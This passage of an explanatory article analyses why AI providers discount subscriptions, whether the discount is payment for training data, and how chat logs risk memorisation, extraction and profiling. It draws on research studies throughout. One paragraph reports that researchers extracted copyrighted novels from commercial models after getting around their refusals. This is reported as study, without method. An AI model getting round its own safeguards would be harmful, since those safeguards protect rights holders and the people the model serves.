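Serving cost also understates what a subscription costs a provider with no spare capacity. Each token a subscriber uses is one an API customer would have bought, so the provider loses the full API price. Break-even falls to P / V, or 2.5% for Claude Max 20x and 1.4% for ChatGPT Pro 20x. Anthropic may have been close to this position in 2026. It told investors that demand exceeded its available computing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company blamed a quarterly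 operating loss of $567 million mainly on computing it had bought under short-term commitments, at a much higher price than under its long contracts.

Average utilisation would show whether the plans lose money, but neither company publishes it. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculated in May that his previous 30 days of use would have cost $1,199.79 through Anthropic's API and $980.37 through OpenAI's. He calls himself a moderately heavy user and pays each company $100 a month. He used 60% of his Claude plan and 28% of his ChatGPT plan, based on the limits SemiAnalysis found two weeks later. If API prices include a 75% margin, serving him cost Anthropic about $300 and OpenAI about $245.

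Ms Keller's request about her landlord's letter is at the low end of usage. Her lease is perhaps 8,000 tokens long and the letter 270. At the June list price of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, the exchange is worth about 5 cents. Even at the full API price, she would have to send about 400 such requests a month to get $20 worth of tokens out of ChatGPT Plus.

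Anthropic's filing gives some indication of where most people fall. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that people on Claude Enterprise who don't write code averaged under $75 a month. Wallstreetcn adds that the top 5% of Claude Code users spent about 20 times as much. At a 75% margin, $75 of use costs under $19 to serve, less than the price of Claude Pro. Twenty times that costs up to $375, nearly double the price of Max 20x. Employers pay for these accounts by use, so their staff may use them more sparingly than people on a flat fee. Even so, providers probably lose money on heavy coders with personal plans but not on people who only chat.

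### What a provider could gain from cheap plans

Training data, especially transcripts of coding sessions, is one possible return for a company selling a cheap subscription. Kilo argues that AI developers will need new sources of text. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the public internet holds about 300 trillion tokens of human writing, which developers will exhaust between 2026 and 2032.

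Economists use the term data-enabled learning for a firm's use of customer data to improve its product. Each sale brings the firm data as well as money, so it can rationally sell below cost now and recover the loss later. *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, 2023) distinguishes learning across users, where one customer's data improves the product for everybody, from learning within a user, where it improves the product only for that customer. Training on chat logs is learning across users, while an assistant's memory is learning within a user, which gives the customer a reason to stay.

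How much a firm should pay for data depends on how much more data would improve its model. If the ten-millionth transcript improves a model far less than the ten-thousandth did, a company with millions of users should offer little for one more. By Sacra's count, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, yet OpenAI gives a bigger discount than Anthropic. That discount would make little sense as payment for ordinary chats. It makes more sense as payment for coding data, because OpenAI's Codex arrived after Claude Code and had to catch up, but a latecomer would also cut its prices just to win customers.

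Anthropic itself gives winning customers as the reason. According to Wallstreetcn's account of the filing, the company tells investors that developers and other individuals have done much to spread Claude by adopting it themselves and then arguing for it at work. It says this has let it grow with a smaller sales force than other large suppliers of business software. It lists as a risk that a rival with a stronger consumer business might win these people first. Anthropic counts the computing for free access as a sales and marketing expense, along with advertising, staff and partners' fees. These expenses totaled $3.8 billion in the first half of 2026.

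Anthropic books the free plan as marketing, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that the plan isn't run chiefly to gather training data. Software companies commonly book free versions as marketing, whatever else they get from them, even if research and development might seem a more natural heading for gathering data. The entry also covers only free access, so it does not explain why the paid plans are cheap.

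Subscriptions, including the Team and Enterprise plans sold to organisations, brought in 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. The rest came from customers who pay by use. Anthropic can therefore afford to lose money on individuals if a few of them bring in their employers. More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September. At the 15% adjusted operating margin that Anthropic reported for the third quarter, $100,000 of revenue leaves $15,000, enough to cover a year's losses on six subscribers like Willison. But a bigger discount doesn't guarantee such customers. DSHR's Blog points out that businesses had been moving to Anthropic in large numbers while their use of OpenAI stayed flat, despite OpenAI's larger subsidy.

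A provider could also profit from a cheap plan directly if light users paid for heavy ones, as they do at a gym. Suppose again that running Claude Max 20x to its limit costs $2,000 a month, and that the plan has 100 subscribers. Ninety of them use 4% of the limit and cost $80 each. Ten use 60% and cost $1,200 each. Anthropic collects $20,000 and spends $19,200, so it profits overall while losing $1,000 on each heavy user. Real use seems to be about this uneven, judging by the S-1 figures on Enterprise users. Willison reports that only 50 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users paid for a personal plan in February 2026, so OpenAI's paying subscribers also have to help pay for a very large free service.

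Lock-in is the remaining possible explanation. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Anthropic Did Not Make a Mistake in Cutting Off Third-party Clients* argues that a company can justify losing money to build its own ecosystem, and that Anthropic also gets useful material from Claude Code, such as transcripts and records of which edits users accept. But coding agents have not locked users in very firmly. When Anthropic tightened its rules in 2026, some subscribers cancelled and moved their work elsewhere within days. According to Sacra, many companies use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them as new models come out.

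### What refusing would cost if data paid the bill

A small extension of the break-even formula shows what the logs would have to be worth. Let d be the value to the provider of one month's logs from a subscriber who allows training, and s the share of subscribers who do. The provider's average monthly result per subscriber is then

P − uV(1 − g) + s × d

The last term counts only people who stay opted in. The provider spends just as much on people who opt out but gets almost no training data from them.

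In the group of 100, the fees alone covered the cost and d could be zero. Now suppose that fifteen people are heavy users instead of ten. The cost rises to $24,800, a loss of $48 per subscriber, and d has to be at least $48 divided by s:

| Share who leave training on | Value of one month's logs needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 90% | $53 |
| 70% | $69 |
| 35% | $137 |

If 70% of subscribers allow training and each one's logs are worth $69 a month, the provider loses $69 a month for each subscriber who opts out. A provider that depended on this money would have good reason to charge those subscribers more or give them a smaller usage allowance. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI charges subscribers more for opting out.

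The surcharge may be missing for other reasons. If nearly everyone leaves the setting on, a fee for the few who don't would bring in little and attract bad publicity. In Europe, it might also raise the question of whether customers had consented freely. These reasons would have to outweigh the money, which is more plausible if d is a few dollars than if it is $69.

Providers switch training on by default, which suggests that the data has some value to them, and they don't deny this. But the default does not show that they lowered subscription prices to get the data. A company that cut prices only to win customers would still want their logs, because collecting them costs almost nothing extra.

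### Discounts with and without training

Business accounts make a better comparison, since providers don't train on their data by default. Until late 2025, a Claude Enterprise seat included enough use for a typical working day. Anthropic then began charging $20 a month per seat plus API prices for all usage. Willison, citing a company spokesperson, dates the change to November 2025. Willison also found that OpenAI's Enterprise customers were paying API prices for Codex by April 2026. Personal plans kept their discount from API prices.

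This is the best evidence for Vincent's suggestion. Customers who hand over data by default now pay far less per token than those who don't, and Anthropic made the change a month after the October deadline for its personal users to decide whether to allow training on their data.

Willison's simpler explanation is that companies had started to depend on coding agents and would pay the full price. An employer may well spend $1,000 a month on a tool that saves an engineer's time, while a hobbyist would cancel at that price. A seller that can tell the two apart will charge them different prices even if it has no interest in their logs.

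Anthropic's Team plan helps to separate the two accounts, because it charges organisations a flat price and still excludes training by default. Sacra lists the prices:

| Without training by default | Closest personal plan | Difference when billed monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Team standard seat, $25 a month ($20 if billed annually) | Claude Pro, $20 | $5 |
| Team premium seat, $125 a month ($100 if billed annually) | Claude Max 5x, $100 | $25 |

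A seat on a Claude plan for organisations, which doesn't supply training data, costs a quarter more than a similar Pro or Max plan, and part of the difference pays for account management tools. If data paid for most of the discount on Pro or Max, the seat ought to cost several times as much as the personal plan. The comparison is rough because it assumes that the two have similar usage allowances. It also doesn't cover Max 20x, the Claude plan with the deepest discount.

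The timing is also evidence against data being the original motive for the discount. Anthropic added Claude Code to its flat-price Max plan in the spring of 2025, months before its new terms allowed it to train on data from personal accounts, though it may already have been planning that change.

Usage limits are consistent with every explanation for a cheap subscription. A company that wanted logs would cap people whose thousandth session added little to training, and one that wanted to advertise would cap people who cost too much. The deep discount on the top plans is harder to explain by data alone. If data from many users improves a model more than data from a few heavy users, as Jin and colleagues found, a company that wanted data would spread its subsidy across ordinary users instead of giving the most to people who run agents all day.

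### The restriction on outside tools

In 2026 Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their plans through other companies' harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a user's files and commands. People had been running OpenCode and OpenClaw on personal Claude plans at the flat price. Both are open-source alternatives to Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. Critics have read the change as a way for Anthropic to keep the data for itself.

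The first block came in January and affected tools that posed as Claude Code. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* quotes Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, as saying that the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing". According to PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non official Claude API connections* (2026), he said these tools created unusual traffic without telemetry (automatic reports a program sends its maker about how it is running), which made it harder for Anthropic to trace faults, manage usage limits and help customers.

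The mention of telemetry seems to support the idea that Anthropic wanted data, but the outside tools withheld only part of it. The model runs on Anthropic's servers, so the company received the prompts, the files sent to the model and its replies whichever harness a subscriber used. It could not see what happened on the subscriber's own computer, such as whether they accepted or rejected an edit. That information is useful for training, as 12 Grams of Carbon observes, and also for the purposes Shihipar named.

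The general restriction followed on 4 April. Anthropic told subscribers in an email that their plans would no longer cover outside harnesses, beginning with OpenClaw. One subscriber copied the email into the Hacker News post *Tell HN*. People could still use these tools with a Claude account if they paid separately for the extra use. Subscriptions would continue to cover Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

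This time the company cited capacity. Boris Cherny, who announced the change, said that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*. He added that Anthropic was prioritizing customers of its own products and its API. OpenClaw can run an agent around the clock, and Anthropic had already imposed five-hour session caps at busy times.

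In May Anthropic let outside tools back into paid plans, but with a separate monthly credit to cover their use. The credit limits the cost of these tools but doesn't restore the missing telemetry, so cost was probably the main concern. OpenAI took the opposite approach. OpenCode had added support for ChatGPT Plus and Pro plans soon after the January block, and Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reports that OpenAI offered new business customers two months of free Codex. Axios attributes Anthropic's stricter policy to its popularity with heavy coders and its struggle to find enough computing capacity.

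One part of the episode fits the search for data, because Anthropic kept the flat price for its own tools, where it sees the most of what users do. But those tools also tie customers to Anthropic, so a company that cared only about its relationship with customers would have made the same choice. A company that wanted training material also would not miss the OpenClaw users much, because an agent that runs all night without its owner produces long transcripts with few human reactions.

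### Where data has an open price

The motive is easier to see when a company offers the same service with and without data use. Google came close to this with Gemini. In January 2026 Vincent found that the data rules for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, depended on the type of account, and that some accounts were exempt from training. He also found that Google advised individuals not to submit anything they didn't want a reviewer to see. He told readers who worried about their data not to use Gemini unless they paid. Google's paying customers therefore get both some privacy and a larger allowance for their fee, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fee pays for each.

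OpenAI made a more explicit trade on its API in 2025, when it gave some customers a daily allowance of free tokens if they agreed to share their prompts and the replies. The tokens were payment for data, and they cost OpenAI less than their list price. The daily cap also suggests that OpenAI wanted a moderate amount of data from each of many customers, as we would expect from learning curves. The offer shows that a provider will pay something for logs, but not that the much larger discount on a $200 plan is also a payment.

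Takeovers of coding tools are the largest deals in which data may have played a part. In 2026 SpaceX, which owns the model developer xAI, secured an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion and has since bought the company. OpenAI tried to buy Windsurf, a similar editor, for $3 billion in 2025, and Google then paid $2.4 billion for a licensing deal with Windsurf. Kilo argues that subscription revenue alone can't justify such prices and that the buyers wanted the usage data.

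Kilo gives no revenue figures to support this. Its evidence from SpaceX is a phrase in a post on X about Cursor's "distribution to expert software engineers". Distribution normally means a way to reach customers, and Kilo says only that the phrase sounds more like a description of a data asset. SpaceX presumably valued both the customers and their logs, since Cursor was already training its agent on live use. We can't tell from a single price for the whole company how much SpaceX paid for either.

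### Which explanation fits best

The evidence favours explaining Anthropic's cheap subscriptions as a mixture of customer acquisition and light users paying for heavy ones. The case for customer acquisition is fairly strong. Anthropic tells investors that individuals are its route into firms, earns about four-fifths of its revenue from customers who pay by use, and sells Team seats, whose data it doesn't train on by default, at nearly the personal price. How far light users cover the cost of heavy ones is less certain, because it depends on an average that Anthropic keeps private. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI, because its discount is larger and the S-1 describes only Anthropic.

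Data is probably a secondary benefit of subscriptions for providers. They want the logs and have occasionally paid for them, and coding transcripts may be valuable enough to influence how generous the top plans are. But people who opt out of training pay the same price, and Anthropic has limited its heaviest users. Both facts are hard to reconcile with Kilo's claim that subscriptions exist mainly to collect logs. Either company could change this judgement by charging users to opt out, or by publishing figures showing that the average subscriber costs it much more than the fee.

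A subscriber who leaves training on is therefore most likely giving the provider something on top of the fee. Turning it off doesn't change the plan or its price. If most subscribers turned it off, s × d would shrink towards zero, and the provider might raise prices or lower limits to compensate. One person turning it off would not have that effect, so the price of the plan is a poor reason to leave it on.

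## Judging whether a model could repeat what you typed

Subscribers lose nothing by refusing to let their chats be used for training, so the decision depends mostly on the possible harms of allowing it. One is that a later model could repeat something from the logs to a stranger. A model has memorised a passage from its training data if it has stored the passage closely enough to reproduce it. Extraction means getting the passage out by prompting. A model can have memorised a passage that nobody has yet extracted.

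Suppose Mr Okafor's project has a settings file with the line "database password: kV7#tq2Lw9", his coding agent opens this file in every session, and the provider trains on his transcripts. Most of the text in them follows patterns that also occur elsewhere, so the model can learn to predict it without storing it. The model can predict "kV7#tq2Lw9" only by storing it, because nothing elsewhere helps to predict that string. Each copy changes the weights slightly in the same direction, so rare strings that appear several times are most at risk. King and Saade (2026), in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, add that models also tend to retain what they see late in training, which is when developers fine-tune them.

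### How researchers test for memorisation

The most common test checks whether a model can complete a passage from its opening. As Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues describe it in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers prompt the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data, and count a success if it continues with exactly the other 50.

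As a control, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recommends running this test on similar text that the model never saw, because a capable model asked to repeat a passage will do so whether or not it was in the training data. People who test an assistant on themselves need the same caution. If ChatGPT tells Ms Keller her street, it may have taken the address from its memory of her earlier chats, the current conversation or a web search.

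A second method is to plant invented secrets, which researchers call canaries, in the training data. They then check how highly the finished model ranks the true secret among all the possible ones. If there are N possibilities and the true one has rank r, then

exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r

For a four-digit code, N is 10,000. A model that has not memorised the code will typically rank it around 5,000th, which gives an exposure of about 1. A model that ranks it first has the maximum exposure, 13.29. Exposure can reveal partial memorisation before the model writes out the code.

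Membership tests only estimate whether a record was in the training set. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models on different parts of a collection of web text. This let them compare how well models predicted a passage's words when they had trained on it and when they had not. They scored the test by how often it rated a training passage above an unseen one, so guessing would score 0.5. Under ordinary training conditions, the score stayed below 0.7. In one experiment, training on half the data twice instead of all of it once raised the score from 0.620 to 0.744.

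Success on this test did not correlate with extraction, so even reliable evidence that a provider had trained on Ms Keller's lease would not mean that the model could reproduce it. An outsider could hardly run the test on ChatGPT, because it requires training many comparable models.

### What models have repeated

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could extract hundreds of training passages word for word using only prompts. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that these included rare and sensitive material. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues used simple, repetitive prompts to extract training text from the version of ChatGPT available then.

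Commercial models have since gained stronger safeguards, but they still hold a lot of text. In the summer of 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract published books from four of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of a Harry Potter novel, while GPT-4.1 stopped after part of the first chapter. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 fell in between. Most attempts on other books produced a tenth of the text or less. The two models that refused at first produced text once the researchers got around their safeguards, so a refusal doesn't mean that a model hasn't memorized the text. But few chats are like a famous novel, which has probably gone into training many times, in copies and quotations, and whose opening words anyone can look up.

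*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines the later stages of training, where chat logs are more likely to be used. The researchers chose models whose post-training data is public and prompted them with little more than the marker that opens a user's turn. The models produced many questions close to those in the training data, and repeated some questions from reinforcement learning word for word. This surprised the researchers, because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and doesn't directly make the questions more probable. The method can't be applied directly to closed assistants, because their users can't control that marker.

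A model can reveal what a conversation was about without quoting it. Barbero and colleagues compared texts by meaning and estimated that matching by wording would have undercounted the extracted data at least tenfold. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) counts a restaurant-booking bot as having memorised a request if it can produce the recorded details (expensive, Chinese, north of town) without seeing the conversation.

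*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites some earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training passages. These are averages for particular models and methods, so you can't use them to work out the odds that a model has memorised one password.

### How much repetition matters

Experiments with planted secrets come closer to those odds. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned four small models on data that contained email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. They then prompted each model with the text that came before the address or number. In one experiment they used the same 50 secrets at every level of repetition with the model Gemma-2-2B:

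| Copies in the training data | Secrets recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 50 | 98% |

Results varied widely between models. At 20 copies, the researchers recovered 94.7% of the secrets from LLaMA-3.2-1B but only 7.7% from Gemma-3-1B. All four models are far smaller than those behind the leading assistants. The text around a secret was also identical in every copy, which is roughly true of a settings file but not of an address mentioned in twenty different chats.

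In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that repetition alone is a poor predictor of whether a model can repeat a secret from its training data. They added 64 invented customers with four-digit codes to a set of bank enquiries and fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on it. The reply always contained the customer's code. In one version of the data, the customer's message contained the code too, and in the other, "[redacted]" replaced it. The researchers then tested the models with the code hidden from the message. The model trained on the first version had a median exposure (a measure of memorization) below 1.2 even after 64 appearances of the code, barely better than guessing. The model trained on the redacted version reached the maximum exposure by 16 appearances.

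When the code was in the prompt, the model learned to copy it and didn't need to store it. This is reassuring for ordinary chats. If Ms Keller types her bank details and the assistant puts them in her letter, fine-tuning on that exchange mostly teaches copying. The result also suggests a danger that the experiment did not set out to test. If a privacy filter removed the details from her message but missed them in the reply, it would recreate the worse case, in which the model has to store the details because it can't copy them.

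Exposure also depended on when a code appeared in training and how often other codes were repeated, so no number of repetitions is safe in general. Codes that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.68 when they came early in training and 13.29 when they came late, though the early codes scored higher when the researchers shrank the weight changes as training went on. Codes that appeared four times scored 3.36 when every planted code had the same number of copies, and 13.29 when others appeared more often.

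Many secrets appear only in what the user typed. The kind of fine-tuning OpenAI studied trains the model to predict the reply and not the prompt, which gives those secrets some protection. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested how much protection this gives, using 26,306 German hospital letters with patients' names in the input but not in the output. They gave a small Llama model the text before a name and the name's first letter. It produced the right name 91 times after fine-tuning, compared with 25 times before, but the correct answers included only 15 different names in each case. Models with 8 to 12 billion weights showed no consistent increase. Information in prompts can therefore leak, but the effect was modest. A provider that used whole logs in pretraining would remove this protection, because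 pretraining teaches the model to predict all the text.

A secret that nobody can extract from a model today may become extractable later. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had learned people's email addresses and then mostly lost the ability to recall them. Further fine-tuning on data without any real addresses raised recall by 6 to 21 percentage points. It had no such effect on a matched model that had never seen the addresses, and it worked much less well for random strings than for addresses, which often follow from a person's name. An attacker has to be able to fine-tune the model, so the risk is greatest for models with public weights.

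### Removing duplicates and personal data

Providers can remove repeated passages before training to make a model less likely to reproduce them, and OpenAI reports that it does. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) found that the rate at which models reproduce a passage grows faster than the number of copies, so cutting ten copies to one should reduce the risk by more than a factor of ten. But a program that looks for repeated passages may miss a password that appears in twenty different conversations, because the text around it differs each time.

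Filters for personal data work best on things with a fixed format, such as phone and card numbers. Szep and colleagues concentrated on names because simple pattern-matching rules can't reliably find them, and the same is true of a password made from ordinary words. An unpublished idea has no format for a filter to match. *Gemma* (2024) reports that Google's first Gemma models memorised some potentially personal data even though Google had filtered their training data. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found no personal information in the memorised text its test turned up, which puts the rate below what the test can detect.

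These results concern web text and similar sources. Outsiders know much less about how providers clean chats, but even a filter that caught 99% of a million passwords would miss 10,000.

Developers can also reduce memorisation by stopping training early, but Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TRAP* that this helps least with rare strings inside otherwise ordinary text, and most secrets are strings of this kind. Their method trains two models, each on half of the data, and penalises the first wherever it is more confident than the second. On student essays and clinical cases, this brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model, with little loss of quality.

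### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these defences that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let D be the training data, D′ the same data without one record, and M the training procedure, which includes some randomness. Let S be any set of possible results, such as all the models that would give out Ms Keller's door code when asked. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, state the condition as

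P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, including a record in the training data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a very small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. Developers usually provide this guarantee by capping each record's influence on the weights and adding random noise.

Suppose the door code has six digits. A model that never saw it has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so training on the record can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a million. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model that Google trained with this guarantee and a δ of about one in nine billion.

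The guarantee covers one passage of 1,024 tokens, though, and counts a repeated passage as a separate one each time. By the simplest rule that Chua and colleagues give, a secret that appears in k passages has a guarantee of only k × ε:

| Passages with the door code | Combined ε | Highest possible chance that the model gives the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 in a million |
| 3 | 6 | about 400 in a million |
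| 5 | 10 | about 2.2% |
| 7 or more | 14 or more | No limit |

These are upper limits, and researchers know tighter ones for the usual training method. Actual leakage may be much lower. Noor and colleagues used ε = 5 per record and recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts, even from secrets with 50 copies. But a per-passage guarantee is weakest for the people who use an assistant most, because they contribute the most passages. In the archive of company emails that Chua and colleagues used, the median sender had written 2 messages and the busiest 5,049.

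A developer can instead treat everything from one person as a single record. Google did this for Gboard, its phone keyboard. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) explains that protecting single examples might not stop a model from memorising the data of a user who contributed many. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* reports that Gboard's Spanish model reached ε = 8.9 in 2022. That is a loose limit, about 0.7% for the door code, but it holds however often the user typed the code.

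No provider of a chat assistant appears to have announced that it trains on logs with differential privacy. A plausible reason is that the technique lowers model quality. Google said that VaultGemma, which it trained with differential privacy, performs about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. In Noor and colleagues' experiments, adding the noise that differential privacy requires cut LLaMA-3.2-1B's accuracy from 80.7% to 47.4% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The test has three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 33%.

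### What nobody has measured in public

Apparently, no one has published a test of whether consumers' chat logs can be extracted from a leading assistant. The studies above looked for published books, public datasets or planted secrets, mostly in small models. Outsiders testing ChatGPT or Claude don't know which logs the provider trained on, so they have nothing to compare the replies with.

*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) proposes a way around this. An auditor would open ordinary accounts, upload documents containing a marker, ask questions about them and rate the replies according to a fixed pattern. If a later model responded to the marker in the way the ratings had encouraged, the provider had probably trained on those conversations. The researchers tested this on a single machine of their own, not on a commercial service.

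A user could run a simpler test by planting a random string in their chats and asking a later model to complete it. Failure would prove very little, since the provider may have discarded the log or the model may have stored the string without revealing it. Providers could settle the question much more easily by planting secrets in their own training data and publishing the results, and OpenAI's researchers have already shown that they know how to do this.

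### Ranking your own material

Without such a test, users can only compare the things they typed by how hard each is to guess, how often it recurs in their logs, what would happen if it leaked, and whether a stranger could supply the words that lead up to it. Most successful tests supplied those words.

| Material | How often it occurs | Chance that a model repeats it | Harm if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
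| Password in a file an agent opened in 20 sessions | 20 times, with similar text around it | Highest of the four | Serious until the owner changes it |
| Home address in many letters | Often, with varying text around it | Lower, but hard to estimate | Lasting |
| One medical question without a name | Once | Very low | Small unless someone can link it to the person |
| Unpublished idea, explained once | Once | Very low for the wording, unknown for the substance | Permanent |

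Mr Okafor's password comes first because it is random and because the start of the line in his settings file would make a good prompt. It is also the easiest to fix, since he can change the password today and make every stored copy useless, which he can't do with his address.

The medical question is ordinary language that occurs once, and Noor and colleagues recovered essentially nothing at that level of repetition. There is still some chance that a model could repeat it, because, as Szep and colleagues point out, Carlini's team found that models can memorise passages they saw only once. The stored log, which ties the question to an account, is probably the greater risk to the person who asked it.

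Users also can't see how often a provider reuses the same log in training. An idea explained in one chat may become a practice task that a model attempts hundreds of times. The tests in this section mostly look for exact strings, so they would not detect it if the model then gave the same idea to someone else in different words. Nobody has measured how likely that is. A researcher or inventor whose work depends on an idea staying private therefore has good reason to keep training off when discussing it, even though a model is unlikely to quote them.

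## Judging what stored logs reveal about you

Ms Keller's lease stays in her chat history whether or not OpenAI trains on it. Anyone who opens that history can read the whole document alongside her name and other chats, without having to extract it from a model. Even with training turned off, the log exposes what she typed and what a reader can infer from it.

### What people tell assistants

In a survey reported in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), more than 80% of respondents rated chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. The conversations ranked above emails and social media posts in sensitivity, and below texts and phone calls.

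Chat logs reveal a great deal about users. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial detector of personal details on samples of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. It flagged more than 70% of users' queries, although the collectors had already tried to remove such details. That figure overstates the danger, because most of the hits were names of people and organisations, and the detector can't distinguish real people from fictional characters. But the detector also misses sensitive subjects that such tools don't look for, such as drug habits or sexual preferences. When GPT-4 sorted 5,000 conversations by topic, almost 15% touched on such subjects. Personal details also turned up in 48% of translation requests, presumably because people paste in whole letters.

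WildChat's users knew that they were sharing their chats in exchange for free access, so complete private histories are better evidence. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate everything they had ever typed into ChatGPT, 1.24 million messages in all. A language model judged that 34.5% of the messages, about 429,000, contained personal information. Some of the categories, with approximate counts worked out from the published percentages:

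| What the message disclosed | Share of the flagged messages | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Job and education | 25.1% | 108,000 |
| Lifestyle and habits | 18.7% | 80,000 |
| Mental state, personality, mood | 11.6% | 50,000 |
| Location and movements | 11.0% | 47,000 |
| Physical health, diagnosis | 3.9% | 17,000 |
| Account credentials | 1.9% | 8,000 |
| Criminal records | 0.4% | 1,600 |

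Login details are a small category, but they appear in 8,000 messages, or about one in every 155. A stranger who obtained the logs could use those details the same day.

Health comes up more often when whole conversations are counted. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, used a model to analyse 179,057 donated conversations from the same four countries. They found personal health information in 21.31% and a high to extreme privacy risk in 3.62%, for example where a stigmatised condition appeared alongside a precise location. Many of these users have poor access to doctors, so the share with health information may well be lower in richer countries. But people willing to sell their whole history probably have less to hide than average.

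Zaman and Hoque also examined what ChatGPT had saved to its memory. In over 95% of cases, the user's message contained no request to remember anything. Some entries recorded a passing symptom as a lasting diagnosis. The memory is a second record, shorter and easier to read than the log but sometimes less accurate.

### How a model works out what you didn't say

Profiling means using people's data to infer their personal traits, or to sort and target them. Anyone who holds the text can paste it into a prompt and ask a language model to guess the writer's age, home and income and explain its reasons. The model has already learned from pretraining which words go with which places, jobs and ages.

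Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, give the example of someone who complains online about getting stuck at an intersection on the way to work, waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 named Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. Suppose that Ms Keller's log contained no lease and no name, only these invented messages:

| Message | Clue | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| "What's open in the Short North on Sunday?" | A district of Columbus, Ohio | She lives there or is visiting |
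| "Is 3% a bad raise for a school nurse in her tenth year?" | Occupation and length of service | Female, probably in her thirties, income within a fairly narrow range |
| "Can I take ibuprofen with lisinopril?" | A common drug for high blood pressure | High blood pressure, probably over 50 |

The last inference about age is wrong, since Ms Keller is 38. She may have been asking for her father. A careful reader would notice that the inference conflicts with the second message, but a system that processes millions of logs may not.

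Several weak clues together can be strong evidence. If a clue is three times as common among people who have some trait as among people who don't, it triples the odds that the writer has it. Suppose 1 user in 100 has the trait, which is odds of 1 to 99. Five such independent clues raise the odds to 243 to 99, or a probability of about 71%. Real clues overlap, so the gain is usually smaller, and a language model doesn't do this calculation explicitly. But the calculation explains why a year of harmless questions can reveal something that no single question does.

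Staab and colleagues ran the first large test of how well language models can infer personal traits from what people write. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and spent about 112 hours labelling the writers' traits by hand. Nine models then guessed the traits from the comments. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time. Its match rate was 97.8% for sex, 86.2% for location, 78.3% for age and 62.5% for income. The models cost a hundredth as much as people and took 1/240 of the time.

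These scores measure agreement with human readers, who could also be wrong, and the researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal such traits. The donated ChatGPT histories allow a stricter test because each donor also filled in a survey. Zaman and Garimella removed every message in which a model found an explicit statement about the writer, such as "as a single mother", then gave the rest to Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta that was far from the best available by 2026. They scored its guesses with weighted F1, which combines how often the guesses are right with how many of the true cases the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

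| Trait | Model | Always guessing the commonest answer | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 | Took about half of the Pakistani users for residents of other countries, often the US or UK |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 | Took about half of the women for men |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 | Identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over |

For a typical donor, the model settled on the right country and gender after reading the first 5% of the history, about 20 messages or fewer. Its errors follow stereotypes. In its explanations, the model treated technical questions as a sign of a man, fluent English as a sign of an American, and modern interests as a sign of youth. A woman who writes software in Lahore is therefore harder to profile correctly. This protects her a little, but she may get adverts, prices or advice meant for someone else.

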